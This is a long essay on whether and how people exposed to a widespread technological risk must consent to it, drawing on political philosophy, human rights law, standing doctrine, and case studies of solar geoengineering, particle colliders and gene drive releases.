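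Dewey defined a public as the people whom others' dealings affect indirectly, but seriously enough that someone needs to look after the consequences. He considered how widely the consequences spread, how long they last and how serious they are, but gave no number at which a matter becomes public. He thought a public acts through officials who look after its interests, and a competent regulator could do that even for a billion people. His account therefore doesn't imply that everyone affected must vote on everything.

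Dewey also saw that large numbers make a public harder to organise. He worried that modern industry had spread its consequences so widely that the people affected could no longer recognise themselves as a group. Villagers downstream of a factory can identify one another and call a meeting. It is much harder for eight billion people to act together when they are exposed to a danger that many of them have never heard of, though they need someone to look after their interests just as much.

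In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner wrote that innovations are "similar to legislative acts or political foundings" because they can shape public life for generations. One of his examples was a mechanical tomato harvester developed at the University of California. It was so expensive that only large farms could use it profitably. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner didn't think anyone had planned this. But if a bill had proposed the same changes, small farmers and farm workers could have lobbied against it and voted against the politicians who passed it.

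A technology is most like a law when people can't avoid its effects. A law binds even those who dislike it, whereas people can ignore many inventions. The inventor of the ballpoint pen did not govern the billions of people who have used one, so a technology isn't like a law just because it reaches many people.

### Does dominating more people make it worse?

Maheshwari and Nyholm think the wrong is having unchecked power over other people's safety. Besides the self-driving cars in Chandler, they discuss janitors who cleaned offices in March 2020 without being told that people infected with the coronavirus had used them. The company had kept its technology and finance staff fully informed. A janitor in a similar position at another firm asked, "So who guarantees my safety?"

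Maheshwari and Nyholm draw on the republican tradition of political thought, which holds that a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master could change his mind. Similarly, a company that could endanger everyone whenever it chose would dominate people even while it behaved carefully. Promising to be careful wouldn't solve the problem, but giving someone else the power to stop the company might. Maheshwari and Nyholm suggest including the people at risk in the decision, so that they can challenge it and hold the company to account.

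They treat domination as a matter of degree, worse when it covers more of a person's important choices and when the safeguards protecting her are less reliable. They don't measure it by the number of other people in her position, so a lone janitor can be as badly dominated as one of ten thousand.

Numbers could still make a difference indirectly. Large groups are harder to coordinate but can be powerful when they act together. A janitor who refuses to clean an infected office may lose her job, whereas a thousand who refuse together may close the building. A worldwide danger also removes the option of moving away, which a family in Chandler had, though moving would have been a burden.

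Whether dominating eight billion people is worse in itself than dominating one depends on the earlier dispute about aggregation. Someone who adds up wrongs will say it is worse, while someone who considers each person's complaint separately will find eight billion equally serious complaints.

The theory may also imply that too many acts are wrong. People who throw a frisbee in a park put others at slight risk without asking them. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that even if this involves some domination, the benefits of letting people play can outweigh it. But that is hard to reconcile with their claim that dominating people is likely to be wrong whatever the benefits. An AI company could also say that its benefits are far greater than frisbee's. A better distinction may be that other park users risk only minor injuries and are equally free to play.

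### Can the public decide well?

Some people oppose democratic control because they think the public knows too little. Hardly anyone, for example, could have checked the calculation that a nuclear explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. A large electorate makes this problem worse, because a voter whose ballot is very unlikely to change the result has little reason to spend weeks studying the question.

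John Stuart Mill proposed giving educated people extra votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject this because technical knowledge doesn't give anyone the right to represent other people's interests. They think experts should gain influence by persuading voters. Dewey similarly wrote that the person wearing a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. A physicist may be able to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but she can't use physics to determine what chance people should accept.

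The comparison is imperfect, though, because people can feel a tight shoe but can't feel the difference between a one-in-a-thousand risk and a one-in-a-million risk. They need experts even to know whether they have a problem. This supports having specialist agencies assess risks while elected politicians oversee the agencies. The Stanford post accepts this arrangement and says it would be disastrous to put the daily decisions of American drug and environmental regulators to a national referendum.

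Experts may also claim to know what would be good for everyone. Joshua Horton and David Keith argue that there is a moral obligation to research solar geoengineering for the sake of the global poor, whom climate change will hurt most. Hourdequin (2018), in *Climate Change, Climate Engineering, and the ‘Global Poor’*, objects that this takes for granted who may decide what is fair. For example, splitting a pie equally between two people seems unfair if one of them baked it and the other stole it. Hourdequin argues that when people disagree about which principle applies, a small group shouldn't choose for everyone else. Some people in poor countries might worry more about who would control the climate than about the heat. Hourdequin doesn't claim that they would, but thinks the research shouldn't proceed on the assumption that they wouldn't.

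An informed majority can still act unjustly, for example by voting to put a hazardous plant beside a small minority. A bigger majority would only make the minority's defeat more certain. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that proportional power protects individual rights, because a person usually has far more at stake than anyone else in what she believes or where she lives. But the residents near the medicine factory lost even though each had far more at stake than anyone on the other side. To protect them, a democracy would need to limit what voters may impose, however the votes are weighted.

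### When no electorate exists

The political scientist Robert Dahl thought the all-affected principle was probably the best general principle of inclusion, but he saw that it could give foreigners a claim to vote. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should be allowed to vote in American elections because the results affected them so much. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept this kind of implication, and think that problems with worldwide consequences call for some kind of world government.

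Even without a world government, being able to act doesn't give anyone the right to. If two neighbours both claim a field and no court can hear the case, being stronger doesn't make one of them the owner. Fung and Gray point out that people can also have influence without a vote. They might have a right to speak at a hearing, or decision-makers might have a duty to review how their choices affect outsiders. Unlike a world election, a duty to review effects on foreigners could begin in a single country. But it is a much weaker protection than a vote, because the same people would still make the decision after reading the review.

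Companies can answer that they already have enough authority, because they obey the law and their customers are free to leave. Brighouse and Fleurbaey agree that consumer choice is a form of power. They think leaving can replace voting in large, anonymous groups if the decision doesn't need to reflect people's interests in much detail. This may justify letting a company set the price of its chatbot, but people who never used the chatbot can't put pressure on the company by leaving.

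Obeying the law is a better answer, but its strength depends on the law. If an elected legislature has considered a risk and chosen to permit it, the company can claim some democratic authority for imposing it on that country's citizens. The absence of a ban is much weaker evidence of permission when the legislature has never considered the risk.

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that wider public participation in decisions about AI is largely unnecessary and could do harm. He thinks the calls for participation don't answer a real need to make these decisions legitimate, and that participation would duplicate existing forms of government. It also takes time and money, which can create new injustices, and the public may overlook important moral problems. He also doesn't think participation is the right remedy for the injustices that lead people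 to ask for it. He would rather make the agencies and executives who already govern AI more democratic.

These are good reasons not to consult everyone about every design choice, but they are less persuasive against requiring public authorisation for a risk to everyone's life. Himmelreich's own proposal could help provide that authorisation. An agency answerable to an elected legislature could have the power to refuse a release, without asking millions of people to study the model. But if the agency were American, about 96% of the people at risk would have no vote for the legislature overseeing it, and would have to rely on their own governments to negotiate a say for them.

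## Human rights when very many people are affected

People who have no vote on a dangerous project may still have rights against it. A human right belongs to each person individually, and a majority can't vote it away. In the medicine factory example, ten residents lost a weighted vote to ten million beneficiaries. But if a 10% risk of death violates the residents' right to life, the vote doesn't make the factory permissible.

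It is wrong to violate even one person's rights. A government that tortures one prisoner has fully violated his right not to be tortured. If it tortures a million, someone who adds up wrongs will call that far worse, but each victim has the same complaint as the first. Some legal categories do depend on scale. Murder is a crime against humanity only if it is part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. But a single killing within such an attack is enough for a conviction, and the victim had the same right to life as the victim of an ordinary murder.

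### When a risk violates a right

If people have a right not to be killed, they plausibly also have a right not to be put in danger of death by others. But driving, cooking with gas and flying aircraft all endanger somebody, so such a right might forbid them. This is the difficulty named in the title of Endörfer's 2025 article, *Human Rights Against Climate Risks and the Problem of Paralysis*. Climate change makes it acute because almost everything people do emits some carbon dioxide and adds slightly to the danger for everyone else.

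Some philosophers doubt that a mere risk can wrong anyone. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) discusses an argument by Stephen Perry to this effect. In the example, a workplace toxin makes a quarter of workers seriously ill. If it harms only workers with some hidden trait, no individual worker has a 25% risk, because each either has the trait or lacks it. The figure describes only the workforce as a whole. Steigleder replies with a case in which Smith finds a pistol, aims it at Jones without knowing whether it is loaded, and pulls the trigger. The pistol is empty, so Jones was never in danger, but Smith still should not have done it. Steigleder concludes that the moral judgment depends on the danger a reasonable person would have assumed beforehand.

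He avoids paralysis by giving people two rights. Everyone has a right not to be exposed to relevant harms without sufficient reason. Everyone also has a right, within limits, to do things that endanger others, because banning all such acts would restrict people's freedom too much. He therefore generally permits "F-risks", or risks to freedom. These include risks of moderate or fully compensable harm, such as the risk from drinking coffee over a borrowed book. They also include the risk of killing a single person when the agent can control that risk, as in careful driving. All other risks are "W-risks", or risks to well-being, which are wrong to impose without a special justification.

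In this classification, a risk that seems controllable is an F-risk if it threatens only single individuals, but a W-risk if it would affect "a great many people". So a careful operator would need special justification to endanger a city, but not to endanger one pedestrian.

Steigleder says little in defence of this, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that each person holds her right individually. A pedestrian in the city may face the same danger as the pedestrian on her own. One possible defence is that low estimates of *p* deserve less trust when experience can't correct them, as with a potential catastrophe. But this reason for distrust would apply equally to an untested machine that endangered one person.

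Steigleder accepts three justifications for a W-risk: the people exposed consent to it, it protects someone else's more urgent rights, or it is unavoidable in a practice that better protects everyone's rights. Criminal courts, for example, cannot avoid some risk of convicting an innocent person. The third justification is the most useful for new technologies, but it requires society to act as an insurer and support the victims, because everyone benefits while the harm falls on a few.

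This condition gives a reason to treat a risk shared worldwide more strictly than separate risks, without adding up deaths. A country can support the families of people who die in separate industrial accidents, but nobody can insure humanity against an event that kills everyone. A technology that carries such a risk therefore can't meet the condition, however small *p* is. Steigleder doesn't draw this conclusion, but he recommends special precaution against catastrophic risks, even if some of the measures prove excessive.

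### The right to life

The main treaty on these rights is the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR)* (1966), which came into force in 1976. Article 6 protects everyone's "inherent right to life" and forbids states to take life arbitrarily. The Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts, monitors compliance with the treaty and publishes interpretations of it.

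The Committee set out its current view of Article 6 in *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018. A state must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to their lives, including threats from private companies, and can violate Article 6 by failing to do so even if nobody dies. It must take reasonable measures that do not place a disproportionate burden on it. The Committee also holds states responsible for activities on their territory that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on the lives of people abroad.

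Not all governments accept all of this. If they did, a foreigner endangered by an American laboratory would have a claim against the United States despite having no vote there. *Climate Change, Human Rights, and Extraterritorial Obligations* (2026) says there is no legal consensus about whether states are responsible for the effects of their emissions on human rights abroad. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a claim by six young Portuguese people against 32 other countries over climate change because they were not within those countries' jurisdiction, reasoning that would apply equally to six million foreigners.

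The word "foreseeable" does make *N* relevant. If a government lets a company expose one person to a one-in-a-million risk of death, nobody would expect her to die. If it lets the company expose a billion people to independent risks of that size, it can foresee about 1,000 deaths, though not whose they will be. The government's duty can therefore grow stronger as *N* rises, even if *p* stays fixed, much as Lenman argued about speed limits. If the risk is shared, a death is no more foreseeable among a billion people than for one.

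The Committee nevertheless treats nuclear weapons as a special case. It considers their use, and even the threat of it, incompatible with respect for the right to life, because they are indiscriminate and can destroy life "on a catastrophic scale". It doesn't say whether the scale alone would be enough. For autonomous weapons, the Committee reverses the burden of proof, holding that states should not develop them without first establishing that their use would conform with Article 6. It is concerned that machines lack human compassion and judgment, which could matter even if only one person were in danger.

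### Is a release an experiment?

Article 7 prohibits torture, cruel treatment, and "medical or scientific experimentation" on anyone "without his free consent". Van de Poel regards introducing almost any untried technology as a social experiment. If it also counted as an experiment under Article 7, anyone exposed could stop it by refusing. According to the Committee's *General Comment No. 20* (1992), the article allows no limitation, even in a public emergency, and states must also protect people from private parties who breach it.

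The history of the article suggests a narrower meaning. *Human Subject Research* (2018) traces it to the drafters' broad agreement on responding to the atrocities in the concentration camps. A drafting history, *Article Seven, International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, adds that delegates worried about hindering legitimate research. The sentence on experiments also begins with "in particular", which presents experimentation without consent as a form of cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. Releasing a new product to the public doesn't usually resemble such treatment.

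But the delegates also broadened the article. An earlier draft had covered only experiments "involving risk" that a person's own health did not require. They deleted this qualification because they thought the word "experimentation" already excluded treatment for a patient's benefit. As a result, the article contains no minimum level of risk. An experiment requires each subject's consent even when *p* is tiny, whether there is one subject or a million.

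The UN Human Rights Committee once came close to applying the article to large-scale tests. In *General comment No. 7* (1982), it urged scientifically advanced countries to pay more attention to consent, including for "peoples and areas outside their borders if affected by their experiments". The mention of areas suggests that the Committee was thinking of something other than clinical research. When it replaced this comment ten years later, the Committee repeated the requirement of consent and stressed the protection of prisoners, but left out the passage about people abroad.

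A broad reading of Article 7 would also again give every affected person a veto. The article has no exceptions, so every trial of a new road layout would need the consent of every driver who used the road. It therefore makes sense to limit the article to experiments in which researchers use people as subjects. That would exclude the bystanders to the first atomic bomb test, who would do better to rely on Article 6.

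### A say in public affairs

Article 25 gives every citizen the right to take part in public affairs, "directly or through freely chosen representatives". In *Marshall v. Canada* (1991), the Human Rights Committee considered how much this right guarantees to people directly affected by a decision.

In the 1980s Canada held constitutional conferences on the rights of its indigenous peoples. It invited four national associations to speak for about 600 groups. Leaders of the Mikmaq, who had their own treaties with the British and French, asked for a seat and didn't get one. They had not chosen the association that was supposed to represent them, and it presented none of their position papers.

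The Committee agreed that the conferences were public affairs but found no violation. It reasoned that public affairs always affect large parts of the population, and that elected representatives normally handle them. Article 25 therefore gives no affected group, "large or small", an unconditional right to choose how it takes part.

This makes it harder to find the all-affected principle in the Covenant. Citizens are normally among very many people affected by a government decision, so that can't by itself entitle them to more than a citizen's usual share in government. Foreigners get even less from Article 25, since it protects only citizens. But the Committee was ruling on how a group may participate, and it assumed that representatives chosen by the people are in charge, so its reasoning gives little support to a company that makes the decision itself.

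### Three challenges to the same nuclear tests

A right is of limited use to someone who can't get a court to hear her case. Lawyers call the right to bring a case "standing", and most courts give it only to people who are themselves affected. They don't hear an *actio popularis*, a complaint on behalf of the general public.

In June 1995, French President Jacques Chirac announced new underground nuclear tests in the South Pacific. Residents of French Polynesia took their objections to three international bodies, and all three turned them away, for different reasons.

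In *Mrs. Vaihere Bordes and Mr. John Temeharo v. France* (1996), the complainants told the Human Rights Committee that France's nuclear tests threatened their right to life. They feared radiation in the food chain and a catastrophic accident if further blasts cracked the atolls. The Committee required a real threat to each of them and found that they had not shown one. It noted that scientists disagreed about the danger to the atolls, and it could not determine who was right.

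Nineteen people complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which at the time screened cases for the European Court. According to European Sources Online, the Commission ruled that "mere suspicion or conjecture" was not enough and declined to judge the competing scientific reports.

Residents also asked the Court of First Instance of the European Communities to suspend a decision by the European Commission concerning the tests. The court's president refused in December 1995. He reasoned that even if the tests harmed the applicants' health, they could harm anyone else living in the area in the same way, so the applicants had no special claim to bring the case.

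Only the third ruling counted it against the applicants that others were in the same position. The first two would have gone the same way if only one person had lived near the atolls. The Human Rights Committee had addressed this point in *E.W. et al. v. The Netherlands* (1993), in which 6,588 Dutch citizens complained that preparations to station 48 nuclear cruise missiles at an air base made the base a target. The government called this an *actio popularis*, a claim brought on behalf of the public. The Committee disagreed, holding that large numbers of people can bring a case if each of them is a victim. But it rejected the complaint because the preparations had not put any of them under an imminent threat. A challenge to the Dutch position on using nuclear weapons failed for the same reason in *Aalbersberg and 2,084 other Dutch citizens v. Netherlands* (2006).

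So the Committee doesn't penalise complainants for being numerous, but it doesn't let numbers make up for a small *p*. This fits the idea that people hold rights as individuals. It also leaves a gap between a state's duties and a person's ability to enforce them. A government that can foresee 1,000 deaths among a billion people may have a duty to prevent them, yet none of the billion can show an imminent threat to herself. Once people start dying, their families can complain, though they may struggle to prove the cause, but nobody could complain after a catastrophe that killed everyone. People endangered by American decisions can't complain to the Committee about them at any stage, because the United States has never accepted the protocol that allows individuals to do so.

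### Harms that everyone shares

The ruling against the Polynesians, who were affected in the same way as their neighbours, followed a principle from *Plaumann & Co. v Commission of the European Economic Community* (1963). In that case, a German fruit importer challenged a decision about import duties on clementines. Under European law, people may challenge a decision addressed to someone else only if it concerns them individually. The court held that it must affect them because of attributes "peculiar to them", or circumstances that set them apart from everyone else. Plaumann lost because the decision affected it as an importer of clementines, a business anyone could enter.

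In *Armando Carvalho and Others v Parliament and Council* (2021), families from five EU countries, Kenya and Fiji, who worked in farming and tourism, argued that the EU's 2018 climate laws were too weak. The EU's highest court refused to hear their case because the laws did not concern them individually. It would not make an exception for fundamental rights, since almost any law could affect someone's rights and the exception would make the requirement of individual concern meaningless.

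Under this test, a claim fails if the claimant is in the same position as everyone else, regardless of how many people are affected. The court once rejected a challenge from the only importer affected by a measure, because others might enter the trade later, whereas each of a thousand people named in a decision could challenge it. A danger to the whole world puts nearly everyone in the same position, so the wider the danger spreads, the harder it is for anyone to qualify.

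National courts can also refer questions about EU law to the EU's highest court. Since 2023, members of the public have been able to demand a review of some EU administrative acts on environmental grounds if at least 4,000 people from five or more member states support the request. This doesn't apply to legislation, so it would not have helped the Carvalho families.

The US Supreme Court rejected the idea behind *Plaumann* in *United States v. SCRAP* (1973). Five law students objected to a 2.5% surcharge on rail freight, arguing that it would discourage recycling and so put more litter in the parks they used around Washington. Anyone who used those parks could have made the same complaint, but the Court thought that was no reason to refuse to hear their case. Otherwise, it warned, "the most injurious and widespread Government actions could be questioned by nobody". The students later lost.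 The Court has since described the ruling as at the outer limit of the law, but mainly because the chain of causes from freight rates to litter was so long.

In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court let voters sue over their lack of information about a lobbying group's political spending, even though every other voter lacked the same information. The Court distinguished harms that many people share from harms that are abstract, such as harm to the general interest in seeing the government obey the law. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that a harm common to the whole public should be addressed through politics. But he accepted that victims of a mass accident can sue, because even if two of them suffer burnt arms, the arms are different. His reasoning also covers a risk of death, since each person has her own life to lose.

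American judges have also considered almost exactly the question of whether *N* matters when *p* is fixed. In 2006 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged a rule that allowed more use of a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The rule gave each person a lifetime risk of skin cancer of about 1 in 200,000. A federal appeals court let the group sue, reasoning that two to four of its nearly half a million members would develop cancer as a result. A group of fifty members could not have relied on that calculation. Three years later, in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, the Supreme Court refused to let an organisation rely on the statistical likelihood that some of its members would be harmed, and required it to identify at least one of them. The dispute resembles the one between ex ante and ex post contractualists, who also disagree about how to treat complaints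 from victims nobody can yet identify.

In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), four older women and an association of more than 2,000 others complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change, which exposed them to dangerous heatwaves. The court observed that climate change can affect an indefinite number of people. To avoid having to hear claims from all of them, it set an especially high bar for individuals, who must face intense exposure to harm and have a pressing need for individual protection. None of the four women met this standard.

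Yet the court heard the association and ruled that Switzerland had violated its members' right to respect for private and family life. The association didn't have to show that any member could have brought the case herself. If rights belong only to individuals, it is odd that a group could complain when none of its members could. The British judge, Tim Eicke, dissented, arguing that the majority had gone further than the court legitimately could. The best defence of the ruling is that letting a representative group sue avoids millions of identical cases while still allowing courts to rule on a widespread danger. In October 2025 the court took the same approach in a case about Norwegian oil exploration, turning away the individuals and hearing the environmental groups, though it found no violation.

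The court doesn't treat every danger to a large population this way. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (January 2025), it considered decades of illegal dumping and burning of toxic waste in an area near Naples with about 2.9 million inhabitants. It let individual residents complain and found a violation of their right to life, without requiring them to prove that the waste had caused any particular illness. It refused to hear complaints from associations and from applicants who lived outside the officially affected towns. The large number of people affected was no obstacle, because the pollution was confined to a defined area and the court could identify who lived there.

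Special exposure can also help complainants when the danger is global. The UN Human Rights Committee (2022) upheld part of a complaint against Australia by Daniel Billy and others, who live on low-lying islands in the Torres Strait. It found that Australia had failed to protect their homes and culture from climate change, though it found no violation of their right to life. A technology that might kill everyone exposes everyone equally, so nobody could base a complaint on special exposure.

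### Colliders in court

Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva, went to court over a danger of that kind. In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt American involvement until the government had completed a safety review, because they feared the machine might create a black hole or a strangelet that would destroy the Earth. The judge dismissed the case because the American contribution of $531 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost, was too small to trigger the environmental law they relied on. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010 on other grounds. It found that Wagner had shown only a speculative fear, and that an American review could not have prevented the disaster because the American government didn't control CERN.

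Neither court objected that Wagner shared the danger with everyone else on Earth. But the second ground would be a problem for most people threatened by a technology in another country. Their own government does not control the project, and the government that does may owe them nothing under its own law.

A German citizen wanted her government to use its influence at CERN to stop the experiments there. The Federal Constitutional Court declined to take the case in 2010. It held that the size of the feared harm, even the destruction of the Earth, did not excuse her from showing some conceivable connection between the experiments and the disaster, and that general distrust of the laws of physics was not enough.

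The German court was right that a large *N* can't replace evidence about *p*. Otherwise anyone could stop any project by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome. But requiring the objector to supply the evidence is harsh when nearly everyone able to assess the risk works in the field that wants to run the experiment. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson proposed that judges who can't check the physics examine whether the experts have a stake in the result and how well their earlier assurances have held up. For example, a judge could ask, without understanding the physics, why physicists first argued that the collider could not make black holes and later argued that any it made would evaporate harmlessly.

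## How the public takes part in practice

Few people who object to a dangerous project reach a court, but many more can speak at a hearing, attend a village meeting or answer a survey. These procedures differ in whom they include and what they let people decide, and some stop working once the number of people exposed, *N*, is very large.

### Hearings and consent

The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 European treaty, gives people the right to obtain environmental information, take part in environmental decisions and be heard in court. Before a government licenses a nuclear power station or a large chemical plant, it must inform "the public concerned", let them comment while all the options are still open, and take due account of their comments. This public includes anyone who is likely to be affected by the decision or has an interest in it, and environmental organisations qualify automatically.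 A 2005 amendment extends public participation to decisions on releasing genetically modified organisms.

The public concerned can include people in other countries. In 2017 the committee that monitors the convention found that Britain had not given people in Germany a reasonable chance to learn about its plans for the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station. Any one German's risk from an accident there is tiny, but a severe nuclear accident can harm people far beyond a country's borders. Because the harm could spread that far, more people had a right to comment, though none of them gained a stronger say.

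The Escazú Agreement, in force since 2021, creates similar rights in Latin America and the Caribbean. It also requires governments to try to identify the people a project would directly affect, to help vulnerable groups take part, and to protect environmental campaigners.

Both treaties work fairly well when *N* is large because they don't require anyone to agree. An agency can lawfully receive ten comments or a hundred thousand. For the same reason, the treaties protect people only weakly. Like the Covenant's right to take part in public affairs, they don't give the people affected control of the decision, so a government may still license the plant after duly considering a hundred thousand objections.

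Indigenous peoples have a stronger claim. Under the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007), governments must consult them in good faith to obtain their "free, prior and informed consent" before approving projects that affect their lands. A people decides through its own representatives, so a single member has no veto. Whether the people as a whole has a veto is disputed, because the declaration isn't a binding treaty and its general rule is about seeking consent. The declaration is stricter about hazardous materials, which nobody may store on indigenous land without consent.

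This is a workable form of group consent because the group already has institutions that can say no. Humanity as a whole has none.

The Oxford Principles, which academics in Britain drafted in 2009, are meant to require wider agreement for technologies with wider effects. Under the principles, governments should regulate geoengineering as a public good and let the public take part in decisions. Researchers should publish their results, independent bodies should assess the impacts, and rules should be in place before anyone deploys the technology. The drafters thought that capturing carbon dioxide and burying it within one country might need only local or national agreement, while spraying aerosols into the stratosphere would probably need global agreement.

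The Breakthrough Institute's *Geoengineering Justice* objects that requiring global consent would let rich, polluting states veto a technology that poor states might want. It imagines five developing countries threatening to cool the planet themselves unless rich countries pay the climate aid they promised. The essay overstates the principles, which ask researchers only to "ideally" obtain consent. But it makes a good objection to any rule requiring consensus among states, which would give Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, the same veto as India, with over 1.4 billion. The essay points out that people in developing countries would have the majority in a world vote.

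### SCoPEx and the Saami Council

Harvard University tried to run a solar geoengineering experiment openly. According to Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) would have released chalk particles from a high-altitude balloon to see how they spread and reflected sunlight. Shaw and Stock write in *An Update on SCoPEx* that in 2019 Harvard set up an external advisory committee, one of the first bodies to devise rules for a particular experiment of this kind.

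The research team, the Keutsch Group, planned a first flight for June 2021 from a space centre near Kiruna, in northern Sweden. The flight would have tested the balloon's equipment without releasing any particles. The team pointed out that more than 300 balloons were estimated to have flown in the stratosphere in 2019. It also promised not to go ahead unless the committee approved.

The space centre is in Sápmi, the homeland of the Sámi. In February 2021, Sámi representatives and three Swedish environmental groups asked the committee to cancel the flight. The Saami Council's *Regarding SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation* (2021) complained that, as far as the signatories knew, the project had not had any dialogue with the Swedish government, Swedish researchers or the Sámi. Harvard had appointed the committee almost entirely from American citizens and residents,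 and nobody on it represented Sweden. The letter added that nobody should advance the technology without "full, global consensus on its acceptability".

At the end of March the Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, called off the flight. The Harvard Crimson's *SEAS Sun Blocking Test Flight Postponed* (2021) attributed the decision to pressure from the Saami Council. The advisory committee recommended flying no equipment in Sweden until the committee had consulted the public there, including indigenous people, and the researchers agreed. In June the Council, supported by 35 indigenous groups, asked Harvard to stop all work on solar geoengineering. The team suspended the experiment in 2023 and abandoned it in March 2024.

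The cancelled flight would have exposed the Sámi to about the same danger as any other research balloon. They objected to the programme it belonged to, and argued in the letter that the flight could not be treated separately from that programme's purpose. But the researchers had argued that no single project should have to settle who may one day cool the planet. If only the flight needed permission, the people living under its path were the right ones to ask, whereas permission for the whole programme would have to come from everyone alive. Neither Harvard's committee nor the Sámi could give that permission on everyone's behalf.

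Requiring full global consensus would give everyone a veto, which would rule out any experiment, however harmless. A weaker requirement would be reasonable, such as letting researchers fly an empty balloon with local permission but having a broader public body approve any move towards deployment.

The Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse supports the research. In *On the Role of Solar Geoengineering in Combatting Climate Change* (2023), he argued that the university should respectfully disagree with the Council and find another site, while giving indigenous people a larger part in environmental decisions. One of his reasons for including them is that he thinks the ecological outlook many indigenous groups share is the best available substitute for the views of future generations, who can't join the debate. That reason has little to do with how many indigenous people a project endangers. His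 advice to move the test is less convincing as a way to respect the objectors, since it resembles what companies testing self-driving taxis did when they moved to Chandler, where the rules were laxer.

### Private ventures

Other open experiments have met resistance. In 2024 researchers from the University of Washington sprayed salt water from a decommissioned aircraft carrier at Alameda, California, to study how to brighten clouds. Poulin writes that the city council learned of the project from the New York Times and voted unanimously to halt it.

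A member of Harvard's committee warns in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* (2024) that, without clear rules for research, public experiences like these two cases could make scientists less open, and reports that one scientist had already said so. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* likewise notes that visible experiments have met strong opposition while similar work advances out of sight.

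Make Sunsets, an American start-up, began launching balloons carrying sulphur dioxide from Mexico in 2022 without waiting for anyone's approval. It sells "cooling credits" to pay for the launches. After the Mexican government announced it would ban the practice, the company moved to Nevada and California. By 2025 it had released about a tenth of a ton of the gas, far too little to affect the climate, and it was still launching balloons in February 2026.

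Stardust Solutions, an American-Israeli company, has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and a way to spray them. According to SRM360's *Stardust*, the company told potential investors in 2023 that it had already run low-altitude outdoor tests, which the public didn't hear about at the time. Stardust says these were only equipment checks, using materials such as the white smoke from air shows. *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology* (Hiar and Mathiesen, 2025) reported that the company would test its particles inside an aircraft in April 2026. According to later reports, it has no current plans for outdoor tests.

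In April 2026 Stardust issued a voluntary code of conduct. *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the company's leaders have promised to allow the use of their technology only if a national government decides that it is safe and necessary. That would take the final decision away from the company, but one government would then be deciding for the whole world.

Stardust published details of its particles in May. In SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling*, the climate campaigner Quentin Scott replied that no nation alone has the authority to alter the world's sunlight, and that companies "certainly do not". Two researchers in Lisbon praised the amount of detail, while the climate scientist Daniele Visioni said that transparency isn't a matter of releasing documents when it suits the company.

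GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from the US Congress's audit office, finds no international consensus on how to regulate the technology and only limited federal oversight. Some American states have banned it, but its effects would cross state borders. Meanwhile the field is growing. In October 2026 more than 250 people from six continents met behind closed doors in Reykjavik to discuss deliberate intervention in the climate, as Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports.

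Harvard agreed to be bound by a committee when it planned a solar geoengineering experiment, and it never released any particles. Make Sunsets, a company that launches balloons to cool the planet, consulted nobody and is still launching them. Voluntary consultation restrains only the groups that accept it, which are the ones that least need restraint, so a duty to consult has to apply to everyone able to use the technology.

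### Gene drives and the size of a community

An animal usually passes a given gene variant to about half its offspring. A gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it, and it can spread even if it doesn't help the animal survive. In *Mice Against Ticks*, Buchthal, Evans and colleagues (2019) think it reasonable to assume that self-propagating drives will eventually affect every population of a target species. They cite as precedent a natural drive that reached wild fruit flies on six continents in the mid-twentieth century. A village that releases such a drive may therefore be making a decision that affects people across a continent.

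Target Malaria, an international research project, hopes to use a gene drive against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. It started in Burkina Faso with modified mosquitoes that carried no drive. Target Malaria's *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa* describes a first release in July 2019. Kupferschmidt (2025) reports in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* that on 11 August 2025 the team released about 16,000 males in the village of Souroukoudingan. These males father almost only sons.

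The project had more permission than most. Target Malaria says that national biosafety and environmental agencies had approved the release in July, and that a research ethics committee and the communities at its field sites had also agreed. But a week after the release the authorities suspended the work, and on 22 August the research ministry ended the project. APAnews' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* reports that officials sealed the mosquito facilities and planned to destroy the remaining samples. A local coalition had strongly criticised the release.

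Without a gene drive, the altered genes should fade from the mosquito population, so the villagers were most of the people exposed and their agreement mattered a great deal. No village could authorise a gene drive for its neighbours, because mosquitoes cross borders. As in Sweden, it was hard to separate a small test from a much larger aim. It is also hard to call the refusal the public's own, because Burkina Faso's military rulers took power in a coup in 2022 and the people who might one day escape malaria had no vote on whether to stop the work.

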